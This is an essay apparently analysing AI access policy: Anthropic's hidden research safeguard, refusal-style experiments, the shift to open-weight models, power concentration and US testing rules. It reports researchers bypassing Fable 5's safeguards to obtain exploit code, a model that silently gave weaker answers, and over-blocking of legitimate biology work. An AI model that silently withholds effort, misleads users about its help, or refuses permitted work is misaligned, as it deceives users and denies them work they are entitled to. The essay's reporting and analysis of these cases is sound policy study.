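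Konwinski also argues on practical grounds that when a company decides which research its model will help with, it may shut out people who would have found its errors. He thinks medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He proposes a "research commons", a shared institution with enough computing power and money for independent scientists to work on frontier AI.

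If Konwinski is right, telling users about a limit won't satisfy those who dispute the company's right to set it. Some reactions fit this. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, credited Anthropic with changing quickly but said the change didn't fully address the broken trust. Others were easier to satisfy. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the hidden version a serious mistake that Anthropic had fixed within 48 hours.

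But someone has to decide what a hosted model will do, and Konwinski doesn't say who should decide instead of Anthropic. A research commons would give scientists an alternative, but it wouldn't determine which requests Anthropic may refuse, and its managers would also have to decide whom to admit and what to publish. His objection is strongest where the operator has a financial interest in the limit, as Anthropic has in slowing down rival developers. It is weaker for requests about pandemic viruses, where Anthropic gains little by refusing and loses some customers.

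### Was it the secrecy or the control?

One reply to the distrust argument is that people resent being deceived more than being refused. Fable 5's visible safeguards interrupted up to 5% of sessions, while Anthropic expected the hidden one to affect 0.03% of traffic. The comparison is rough because sessions and traffic are different units. Still, the hidden safeguard caused the scandal, even though the visible ones clearly affected far more people.

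Lambert found the visible filters for hacking and biology frustrating but thought Anthropic was within its rights to use them. But he called an AI model that gets less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". On the day of the release, he asked why Anthropic didn't simply use a classifier for AI research too, and Anthropic soon did so.

The comparison is imperfect because the hidden safeguard also affected a different group, AI researchers, who follow such releases closely and have large audiences. Biologists had more to complain about. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic admits that it deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. It says the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

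Anthropic's August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Unless the new classifier misses many more dangerous requests than the old one, most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. Professional biologists gained less from the change because Fable still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

Operators can change their limits at will, as critics complain, and customers have no guarantee that next month's limits will be looser. But Anthropic used the same power to correct two unpopular decisions, one of them in two days.

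### An experiment with polite evasion

Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested how people react to different kinds of refusal. For Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 Americans each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot, 3,840 in total. The researchers gave each participant a question and a reason for asking it. The question might be a request for some classic jokes, and the participant might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or someone who wanted to turn the jokes against a particular group. GPT-4o had written all the answers in advance, in five styles:

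| Style | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without a reason |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives the reason |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without useful detail, and never mentions that it is holding back |
| Full compliance | Answers completely |

Participants then rated the answer on seven-point scales for helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again, among other things. Full compliance did best, whether participants were playing honest or malicious users, and direct refusal did worst. Explaining the refusal improved ratings, especially for transparency. Partial compliance was the best-rated way of refusing, and it lowered each of the positive ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did.

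Refusals make people less satisfied and less willing to return, and the way a chatbot refuses matters a great deal. How well the answer matched the participant's expectations explained more of the ratings than anything else, while the participant's supposed motive hardly mattered. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on writing better refusals rather than detecting bad intentions, though they add that detection still has considerable value.

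The popularity of partial compliance is only limited evidence against the idea that concealment causes distrust, because Zheng and colleagues' participants never learned that the chatbot had withheld anything. The experiment shows that people dislike a vague answer less than an open refusal, but not how they would feel after discovering that the vagueness was deliberate. Fable's users did discover this about its hidden safeguard, which created much the same illusion of compliance that Zheng and colleagues describe. An operator that judged its refusals only by customers' immediate ratings might therefore choose a method that is popular until somebody exposes it.

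The study has other limits. Each exchange was a single question and answer, the researchers couldn't confirm that participants stayed in character, and nobody needed the information for real work. Someone who has lost a day's work because a chatbot refused a request may feel more strongly. Participants also rated chatbots, not companies, and those who said they would be less willing to use a chatbot again might not actually stop using it.

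### Would notices and appeals help?

If secrecy causes much of the distrust, operators could restore some trust by showing users each limit and letting them contest mistakes. Anthropic already does some of this. Its apps now label each answer with the model that gave it. Security professionals and life-science organisations can apply to programmes with looser safeguards, and anyone can report a wrongly blocked request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the subjects that trigger the classifiers and warns that a web page or file the model reads can also trigger them.

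Anthropic says these reports help it improve its safeguards, but it doesn't promise to review the user's own case, so a report isn't quite an appeal. It also bills customers for requests that it blocks before the model has answered, if its classifiers assign them to biology, distillation or frontier AI development. Anthropic wants to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and says these categories have the fewest false positives. The charge may well deter attackers, but researchers whose requests are flagged by mistake have to pay it too.

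A real appeal would need a person, or at least a better-informed program, to look at who the user is and what they are doing. That would help someone whose work is repeatedly blocked by the same filter, but it would do little for a company that is under attack and needs an answer immediately, as Hugging Face did in July. It would also show attackers more about what the filter blocks, which is the reason Anthropic gave for secrecy. An operator could partly avoid this by explaining decisions only to users it has already vetted.

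### Why companies use open models

Another part of the distrust argument is that dissatisfied users leave for models with fewer limits. Many companies have moved. In November 2026 two US House committees published a report on American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Uren (2026) in Lawfare, the report found that 60% of American requests in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for comparing models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, measured in tokens. The share across the economy could be higher, because OpenRouter's figures exclude models that companies run on their own computers, or lower, because the marketplace attracts customers who like to switch.

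Measuring by tokens also overstates how much business the closed models have lost. According to the report, American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If 30 times were the average, a customer that sent 60% of its tokens to the Chinese models would spend less than 5% of its AI budget on them.

The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. All three said they choose models by performance, cost, response speed and flexibility. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's models in customer support, contrasted the "limited flexibility" of closed models with the "full flexibility" of open ones. Anysphere built its own programming model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

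None of the three is reported to have cited wrong refusals or distrust of American operators. Flexibility might include freedom from refusals, but it more obviously means that a company can fine-tune the model for its own product. Firms under investigation for using Chinese technology have an incentive to give ordinary business reasons, but other companies give the same reasons. AI Central's *The Undercut* reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expects to save millions, and that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase halved its AI spending by using Chinese models. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-5.5.

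The timing also suggests that price matters more than distrust, at least distrust over Fable 5. *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025) gives the earlier figures in this table.

| Period | What OpenRouter's data measure | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Chinese open models, worldwide | 1.2% |
| 2025, highest level | Chinese open models, worldwide | Nearly 30% |
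| February to early July 2026 | Chinese models, business customers | Over 30% every week, with a peak of 46% in June |
| August 2026 | All open-weight models, US requests | 60% |

The rows measure different things, so they don't form a single trend, but Chinese models had already won a large share months before Anthropic released Fable. The June peak came in the month of the hidden safeguard. However, a government order also took Fable offline for 18 days from 12 June, and AI Central attributes a surge in Chinese models to that outage. A customer who switches because a model is unavailable may learn not to rely on a single supplier, without having any opinion about the model's refusals.

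Some companies choose open models because they are wary of depending on an operator. *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*, published in Hindustan Times, reports that the Singaporean bank OCBC built about 30 internal tools with open models from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The bank said this kept it from being locked into any one of them. Many customers also want to keep sensitive information on their own systems. These precautions are sensible with any supplier, even one that never refuses a request.

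Companies that use open models don't necessarily trust the developers either. DoorDash told the committees that it treats its models' output as untrusted and surrounds the models with its own safeguards. Cursor planned to explore giving up Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Open weights make it easier for a company to use a model from a developer it distrusts, because the company can run the model on machines the developer doesn't control.

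Price and the freedom to adapt a model seem to explain most of the move. Distrust may matter more among people who build open models than among those who buy AI services. Lambert reported that Anthropic's safeguard had given his colleagues in open-model research a common purpose. If they publish stronger models as a result, a safeguard that affected very few of Anthropic's customers could have a much wider effect.

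### Warnings that nobody believes

Distrust could also make people ignore an operator's warnings. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the hidden safeguard strongly supported the view that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". David Sacks made a similar accusation in July, when Amodei didn't sign the open letter on open weights.

A warning is worth less when people think the operator would issue it even for a harmless model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official believes 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous. She expects the operator to warn about 18 of those 20 and to raise a false alarm about eight of the 80 harmless ones. On those numbers, a warning has a 69% chance of being justified (18 of 26). If she then decides that the operator raises false alarms about 48 of the harmless models to frighten people away from competitors,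 that chance falls to 27% (18 of 66), although the models haven't changed.

A public body that sells no models, such as AISI, can limit this damage by testing a model and publishing the result, so that officials don't have to take the operator's word. The operator has to give the testers access and switch off its safeguards for them, but it has good reason to do so if it wants people to believe its warnings.

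It is hard to say how much of the public's distrust comes from controls. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) covers an August post in which Amodei blames a "crisis of trust" that began decades before AI. He writes that ordinary people suspect companies and governments are always "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thinks only results, such as curing cancer, will change their minds, and that AI companies haven't yet delivered on their big promises. His explanation is plausible, because most people have probably never heard of the hidden safeguard, though it also suits Anthropic by putting most of the blame elsewhere. Fewer people are researchers and officials who have heard of the safeguard, but their opinion matters more when a government decides whether to act on a company's warning.

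### Does distrust make people less safe?

When a company moves its customer-service chatbot from Claude to Qwen, Anthropic can no longer monitor that use, but the company had no intention of attacking anyone. Attackers have a reason to switch to open models whether or not they trust the operator, because open models don't refuse their requests. The 60% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how much safety the public has lost.

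Distrust does more harm if it drives defenders to a weaker model or takes revenue from the developers who spend most on safeguards. It could also push those developers to relax their filters too far to win customers back. To customers, a relaxed filter can look the same as a better one. Those who noticed fewer biology fallbacks in August couldn't tell how many additional dangerous requests were getting through, and had to rely on Anthropic's assurance that the classifier still caught harmful requests.

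A little distrust can also be useful if it leads a company to keep a tested backup model, as Hugging Face advised. DoorDash's precautions would protect it from a faulty American model as well as a Chinese one.

Operators can also lose the public's trust by controlling too little. When xAI let Grok undress people in photographs, it faced a public outcry and threats from several governments. If a hosted model helped someone start a pandemic, the damage to trust would be far greater than any caused by wrong refusals, and it would probably extend to operators whose models had played no part. Anthropic accepted so many false positives in biology because it thought misuse there could be catastrophic. That is a good reason to accept some anger from biologists, but it does little to justify the hidden safeguard, since the public would be unlikely to panic if it learned that Fable had helped a rival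 company train its models.

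## Does restricting access concentrate power?

Even a restriction that stops attackers and angers no honest users can be dangerous, because it gives power to whoever controls it. Konwinski's complaint that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make is a recent version of this argument. The strongest form of the argument is that a few companies in control of a very powerful general-purpose technology, or the governments with authority over them, are a bigger threat than the criminals they keep out.

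### Howard's argument

Jeremy Howard, a critic of Fable's hidden safeguard, had made this argument at length three years earlier. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responded to a white paper that called for government standards for developing the most capable models and proposed licensing their developers. Many of the people who wrote the white paper had connections to OpenAI and Google.

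Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model that is incapable of harm, any more than they can make such a computer or pen. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep the model itself from the public and offer a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The people inside the company can still study the full model, retrain it and use it without filters. If AI becomes extremely powerful, they will have an enormous advantage over everyone else.

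Howard expects this advantage to grow, because a company can use its best model to build the next one faster, and its customers' data improves its products. Licensing would make it even harder for newcomers to compete, and he calls the board that would grant the licences "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He predicts that people who want power would try to get jobs on that board or in the companies, and that others would steal the weights. Only groups rich enough to train a model or ruthless enough to steal one would then have full access, and he thinks they could become more powerful than any state.

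He also argues that enforcing the restrictions would require governments to monitor personal computers, since volunteers could train a model together over the internet. He would rather punish harmful uses and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories. He would let everyone have the models because he thinks most people would use them to create and protect.

Others have made similar arguments more briefly. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) write in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that history suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Brooks (2025) warns in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* of a "digital feudalism" in which users can't meaningfully inspect, adapt or control the services they depend on.

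Mythos 5, which is available to chosen partners, and Fable 5, which is available to everyone else, fit quite well with Howard's description of a full model and a restricted service. Other parts of his essay now look wrong. The leading open models come from well-funded companies, not from volunteers pooling their gaming computers. Howard also claimed that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does harm only when somebody uses it. The breach at Hugging Face is a counterexample, because it happened while OpenAI was still testing its models.

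### The danger of a close race

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, agreed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness may make it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI. But he argued that if developers share what they learn, their rivals stay close behind them. The leader then has less time for precautions, and whichever developer skips any safety measure that takes time or reduces performance may win the race.

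A developer with a year's lead can spend six months making a model safer and still be first, but a four-month lead, which closed models had over open ones on average in early 2026, is too short for that. However, a leading developer's closest rivals are usually other closed developers, so keeping a weaker open model off the internet might gain it hardly any time.

Bostrom used "openness" to mean publishing code, algorithms and research, and he didn't discuss a case quite like Kimi K3. He expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good and was unsure about the long-term ones. He favored developers sharing safety methods and letting outsiders supervise their plans, which a company can do without publishing weights. He also noted that monopoly profits pay for research, so forcing companies to be open might slow progress.

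Some supporters of AI safety work also worry about concentrated power. In *Clopen AI*, an article about Bostrom's paper and the debate around it, Krakovna (2016) called the fear justified and reported that safety researchers disagreed with each other about openness.

### Eighteen days without Fable

In June 2026 the US government ordered a company to cut off foreigners' access to hosted models. On 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country.

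The government's letter didn't explain the national security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government didn't publish the order either.

American citizens were still allowed to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed online.

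According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests are right, the government forced a hosted model offline over an ability that people could also get from an open model, which no government can recall.

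On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable came back for users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research.

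Lifting the order didn't end official control. Fortune (2026) described what remained as "essentially a licensing regime" for frontier models. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said his company had to work "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, according to another Fortune article (2026).

These events support Howard's warning about whoever grants the licences more than his fear of companies more powerful than states. Anthropic was worth nearly a trillion dollars, yet one letter made it withdraw its best models. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and it says this order didn't follow such a process.

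A government with this power could use it for purposes other than safety. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. No public evidence connects the June order to that dispute. But when a government doesn't publish an order or explain it properly, outsiders have little chance of finding out whether there was a connection.

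Being able to switch a model off is also one of the main safety advantages of hosting it. If the Amazon researchers had got Fable to design a pandemic virus, most people would have been glad to see it go offline the same evening. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's mistake in June was using a drastic remedy for a minor problem.

Nobody seems to have added up what the outage cost. Customers had been using Fable for only three days, and they could switch back to Opus 4.8 or to a competitor's model. A similar order against a model that hospitals had relied on for years would do much more damage. Anthropic might avoid a total outage next time by checking customers' nationality in advance, but this would help only Americans.

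### What other countries concluded

Foreign governments cared more about the precedent than the length of the outage. Many of their politicians called it a "kill switch". DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and didn't get one. President Emmanuel Macron said France wouldn't buy models from these companies "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". The European Commission said such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

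The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, places it among other cases in which US government decisions cut off access to American digital services. In 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an order from President Trump. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services because of US sanctions. The council warns that running an American service in a French data centre wouldn't remove the danger, and that relying on Chinese models would leave Europe vulnerable too. It wants Europe to reserve some of its publicly funded computing power for developing its own frontier models.

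Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, said Washington's order was the first time a government had told a developer to restrict a specific model by nationality. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes him as expecting companies and governments to look at models from France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and the better Chinese open developers. South Korea was already running a state-backed competition to develop Korean models. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences, which would protect it from problems at Anthropic but not from another order from Washington.

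Europe may not be able to do much about its dependence soon. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the Commission had announced a plan on 3 June for €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, AI and software over ten years, but hadn't settled how to pay for it. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, thinks Europe should build smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match the American ones.

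All these reactions date from the first week, when politicians had good reason to sound alarmed, and many of them already wanted more European technology. Demand for Chinese models was also already high before the order, so the order can't explain all of it.

### Do open weights spread the power?

Downloaded weights do protect a customer from this kind of order. If a French bank runs Kimi K3 on its own servers, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can switch the model off.

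The bank still needs chips to run K3. DW cites an estimate by Clemens Fuest, head of the German economic institute ifo, that the United States controls 75% of the world's AI infrastructure, China 15% and Europe less than 5%. A large bank can afford enough chips, but a school or a small charity can't. If they rent chips from an American cloud company, the US government may be able to cut them off after all. Publishing the weights therefore gives power to many more organisations, but mostly to those that already have money. Bostrom similarly noted in 2017 that free software helps people only if they have the hardware and skill to use it.

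Open weights alone don't stop the feedback loop that worried Howard, in which the companies with the most chips use their best models to build better ones. Training a new frontier model takes far more money and computing power than running an existing one, so the bank can adapt K3 but can't build its successor. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, the bank's model would fall further behind every month.

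The supply of strong open models is also concentrated. Fortune (2026) names GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 as the models changing how people think about AI, and all three developers are Chinese. The Chinese government could forbid the next release or make developers train models to avoid subjects it dislikes. Users can retrain a model that obviously refuses to discuss Chinese politics, but they may not notice a subtler bias. This dependence is milder than dependence on a hosted model, because the government can't recall a model that users have already downloaded.

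In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West found that companies often use the language of openness in ways that concentrate power among a few large firms, according to Voss's summary.

Even so, open models limit the leading companies' commercial power by making it harder for them to exploit their customers. Gordon gives the price of a million tokens of output as $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 for Fable. Customers who don't need Fable's extra ability can leave, so the company selling it has to be more careful about its prices and rules.

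Publishing weights is a much weaker limit on military or political power, which may depend on having the very best model. It also takes nothing away from a laboratory with a stronger unreleased model, so it does little about Amodei's main fear, an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI.

### When small groups have too much power

Spreading power widely can also be dangerous. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from materials such as glass and metal. Most people would never want to use one, but in a world of billions, the few who did could destroy many cities. He hypothesizes that continued technological progress will eventually produce capabilities that make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing people and states from using them.

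Howard's reassurance that most people are not "Bad Guys" doesn't help in such a world, because the good majority would need a defence that works nearly every time, and one may not exist.

An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to compare the two dangers. Suppose three organisations control a very dangerous model, and each has a 1% chance per year of using it to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is about 3% a year. If a million people have the model instead, each with a one in ten million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the total risk rises to almost 10% a year. If each person's chance is only one in a billion, it falls to 0.1%. Nobody can measure such small probabilities, so we can't confidently say which arrangement is safer.

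A real release could expose the public to both risks at once, because the three organisations would probably keep their copies and perhaps have stronger models as well. Wide access might reduce the first risk by helping people resist an organisation that abused its power, but the reduction might be small if the organisation's own model were far better.

Bostrom discusses remedies that include much more intrusive policing, with constant surveillance of everyone, and stronger global government. He admits that such powers could help a tyranny entrench itself. If a technology were as dangerous as the easy bomb, the measures needed to keep it from small groups might create the concentration of power that Howard fears.

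Today's models don't seem to be nearly that dangerous. In the laboratory trial with beginners, hardly anyone completed the core tasks, with or without AI models from mid-2025. The argument about concentration is therefore quite strong for most present uses of AI, including most programming and business work. It would be much weaker for a model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus.

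### Who makes money from each policy

Hardly anyone in this dispute is commercially neutral.

| Group | How it can gain from open weights | How it can gain from restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, such as NVIDIA | More organisations buy chips to run models themselves | Closed developers need many chips too |
| Cloud hosts, such as Amazon | Customers rent computers to run free models | They also sell access to closed models |
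| Closed developers, such as Anthropic | Little, except cheap models to learn from | Fewer cheap competitors, if the rules restrict open models |
| Open developers, such as Z.ai | More users, and income from hosting or licences | New customers when a closed model becomes unavailable |
| Companies that build on others' models, such as Replit | Lower prices and more control | Little |

Bostrom explains that an inventor can profit from a free invention by owning something that it makes more valuable. His example is a software company that gives away a program and sells technical support for it. An AI company can likewise give away the weights of an expensive model and sell hosting, and a chip maker benefits from free models because people need chips to run them.

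Z.ai profited directly from the US ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models. On the Monday after the order, it released the latest version of GLM-5.2, and its shares rose by more than 30%. It said on social media that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". Suppliers outside the United States and China could also offer alternatives. BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* reports that Cohere's co-founder Aidan Gomez called the order "a massive wake-up call". Mistral was in talks to raise $3.5 billion.

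Developers of closed models could both gain and lose from restrictions. A ban on open weights would remove some of their cheapest competitors, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the accusation that lobbyists for large companies exaggerate AI's dangers to get licensing rules with this effect. But export controls on their own models cost them money. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their most advanced models. Fortune suggests that one reason OpenAI supports keeping Chinese models available may be a worry that a government which can ban one company's models will start deciding which models every company may offer.

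These interests are good reasons to check what each party says, but they don't show that any of it is false. NVIDIA would earn more if more people ran open models, but it may still be right that defenders need them. Anthropic would benefit from weaker competition, but it is still true that a published model can't be recalled. Both the July letter and Amodei's reply have financial interests behind them, so those interests can't settle the dispute over open weights.

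A company's interest in a claim matters most when the public has to take its word for it, because the company can mislead people without lying by publishing only the tests that went well. That interest matters much less when outsiders can repeat the work. Anthropic had a strong motive to say that Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable, but anyone with Amazon's prompts and the code Amazon tested could download Kimi K2.7 and check.

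## Which rules lie between free release and full restriction?

Governments have options between letting anyone publish any model and banning open weights. They can require tests before a release, delay it, limit who may download a model, or control the chips and hosting companies that large models need. They can also leave the models unrestricted and make society harder to attack. But people everywhere can download a model within hours of its release in one country, so a rule that would work well worldwide may achieve little if only one country adopts it.

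In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to build its ability to monitor them and to act later if necessary, as Toh and Jain recount in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). As of December 2026, American developers can still publish weights without federal permission.

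### Open unless proven dangerous

In the essay that warned of digital feudalism, Brooks argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce in a less burdensome way. They should weigh proven risks against the benefits. The evidence must also meet a minimum standard of confidence. A frightening forecast isn't enough if experts disagree widely about it, as they did in 2025 about AI's effect on hacking and biological weapons.

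Brooks thinks a model's refusals are only one of many safeguards. A bank can block a suspicious payment, a social network can delete a fake video, and a company that makes DNA can check its customers. Rules aimed at models also tend to burden open developers most. For example, if a law makes developers liable for misuse, open developers can't monitor their users and ban the dangerous ones, as closed developers can. Exempting cheap models doesn't help a company whose open model approaches the frontier.

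A high standard of evidence is sensible when officials can still act after the evidence arrives. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that a new model would help someone cause a catastrophe, but have little confidence in that figure. If a company hosts the model, they can allow it, watch what happens, and order it offline if necessary. If the company has published the weights, they can't recall them, and the first strong evidence of danger may be the catastrophe. The evidence can also change quickly. Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages", and the next month GTG-1002 used Claude for most of the work in its espionage campaign.

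As a fallback, Brooks would require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and document why they decided to publish. This is close to Amodei's proposal to test all sufficiently capable models, although Brooks would apparently let the developer decide whether to publish.

If one country permits open models and its neighbours don't, it in effect decides for all of them, because criminals in the stricter countries can download its models too. Those countries may lose their own developers without becoming much safer.

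### Testing before release

Under a testing rule, evaluators try a model on dangerous tasks before the developer releases it. If the model does too well, the developer has to remove the ability, add safeguards or hold the model back. Evaluators also need to test retrained versions of an open model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The tests could reveal unknown dangers, but somebody has to decide which models are capable enough to need testing.

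Under the European Union's AI Act, the rules for a general-purpose model depend mainly on how much computing power was used to train it. Developers normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Those who publish the weights under a free licence are exempt, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the rules, developers of models with systemic risk, open or closed, must evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and protect them against hackers. A company that significantly changes the abilities or risks of someone else's model can take on a developer's duties itself.

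The Act doesn't forbid anyone to publish weights. Its computing-power threshold is a rough measure of danger, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same computing power. Toh and Jain would therefore use computing power only to set a minimum level of scrutiny, and rely mostly on tests of dangerous abilities.

The Act covers foreign developers who offer their models in Europe, and the EU can pressure those who don't want to lose European customers. A developer that only posts a file on a foreign website has much less reason to cooperate, and Europeans can probably still download the file.

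### The White House framework

The United States has chosen voluntary testing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told officials to develop secret tests of models' hacking skills and assigned the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It expressly ruled out using the order to require licences or permission before a release, according to The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

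On 4 August, officials showed the resulting framework to AI companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define either condition. The government gets 30 days to review a model before release. During that time, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access, and log who uses it.

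Chinese open models seem to fall outside the framework, both because they are open and because their makers are foreign. Reports differ on this, though less than their headlines suggest. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told companies these models would not have to take the tests. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* describes an exemption for open-weight models in general. In the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) describes an exemption for open models made by US companies, which could suggest that Chinese ones must be tested, but also writes that only makers of closed American models would have to submit them.

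A voluntary scheme could hardly have covered them anyway. Companies take part to stay on good terms with the US government, and a person familiar with the discussions says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that "China doesn't care about that".

All these accounts rely on unnamed people because the White House has kept the framework private, and it still hadn't published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, says in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open models might have to undergo review later if their abilities increase sharply.

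Exempting open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. Testing before release matters more for an open model because nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. The best argument for the exemption is that closed models are far ahead at hacking, so new dangers usually appear in them first. Testing closed models can therefore show the government what open models might do some months later. Testing only American open models would also burden NVIDIA and Meta while leaving Moonshot unaffected.

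Secrecy makes the tests less useful to everyone else. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that customers won't know which tests a model took, what counted as passing, or how it compares with other models. They can't use the result to choose between a hosted American model and an open Chinese one. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that a voluntary framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, according to TechCentral.ie.

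Five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They worried that unpredictable restrictions on these models would make Chinese ones look easier to use. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued against a regulatory regime, predicting that it would be obsolete within 48 hours. That is an exaggeration, but a law that names particular tests could become outdated quickly. Congress could avoid this by giving an agency the power to test models and update the tests.

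The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent audits. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would also replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it in November to override only weaker state laws, and that her Republican partner hadn't agreed to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both houses that month, so the next Congress may take a different approach.

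### Three zones for open models

A developer can set its own limits without waiting for a law. Tse and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* offers a method that sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | When a model belongs there | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even after someone removes the safeguards | Publishes the weights |
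| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with additional safeguards | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted users, or hosts the model while evaluating the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a limit set for a danger such as biological weapons | Suspends the release |

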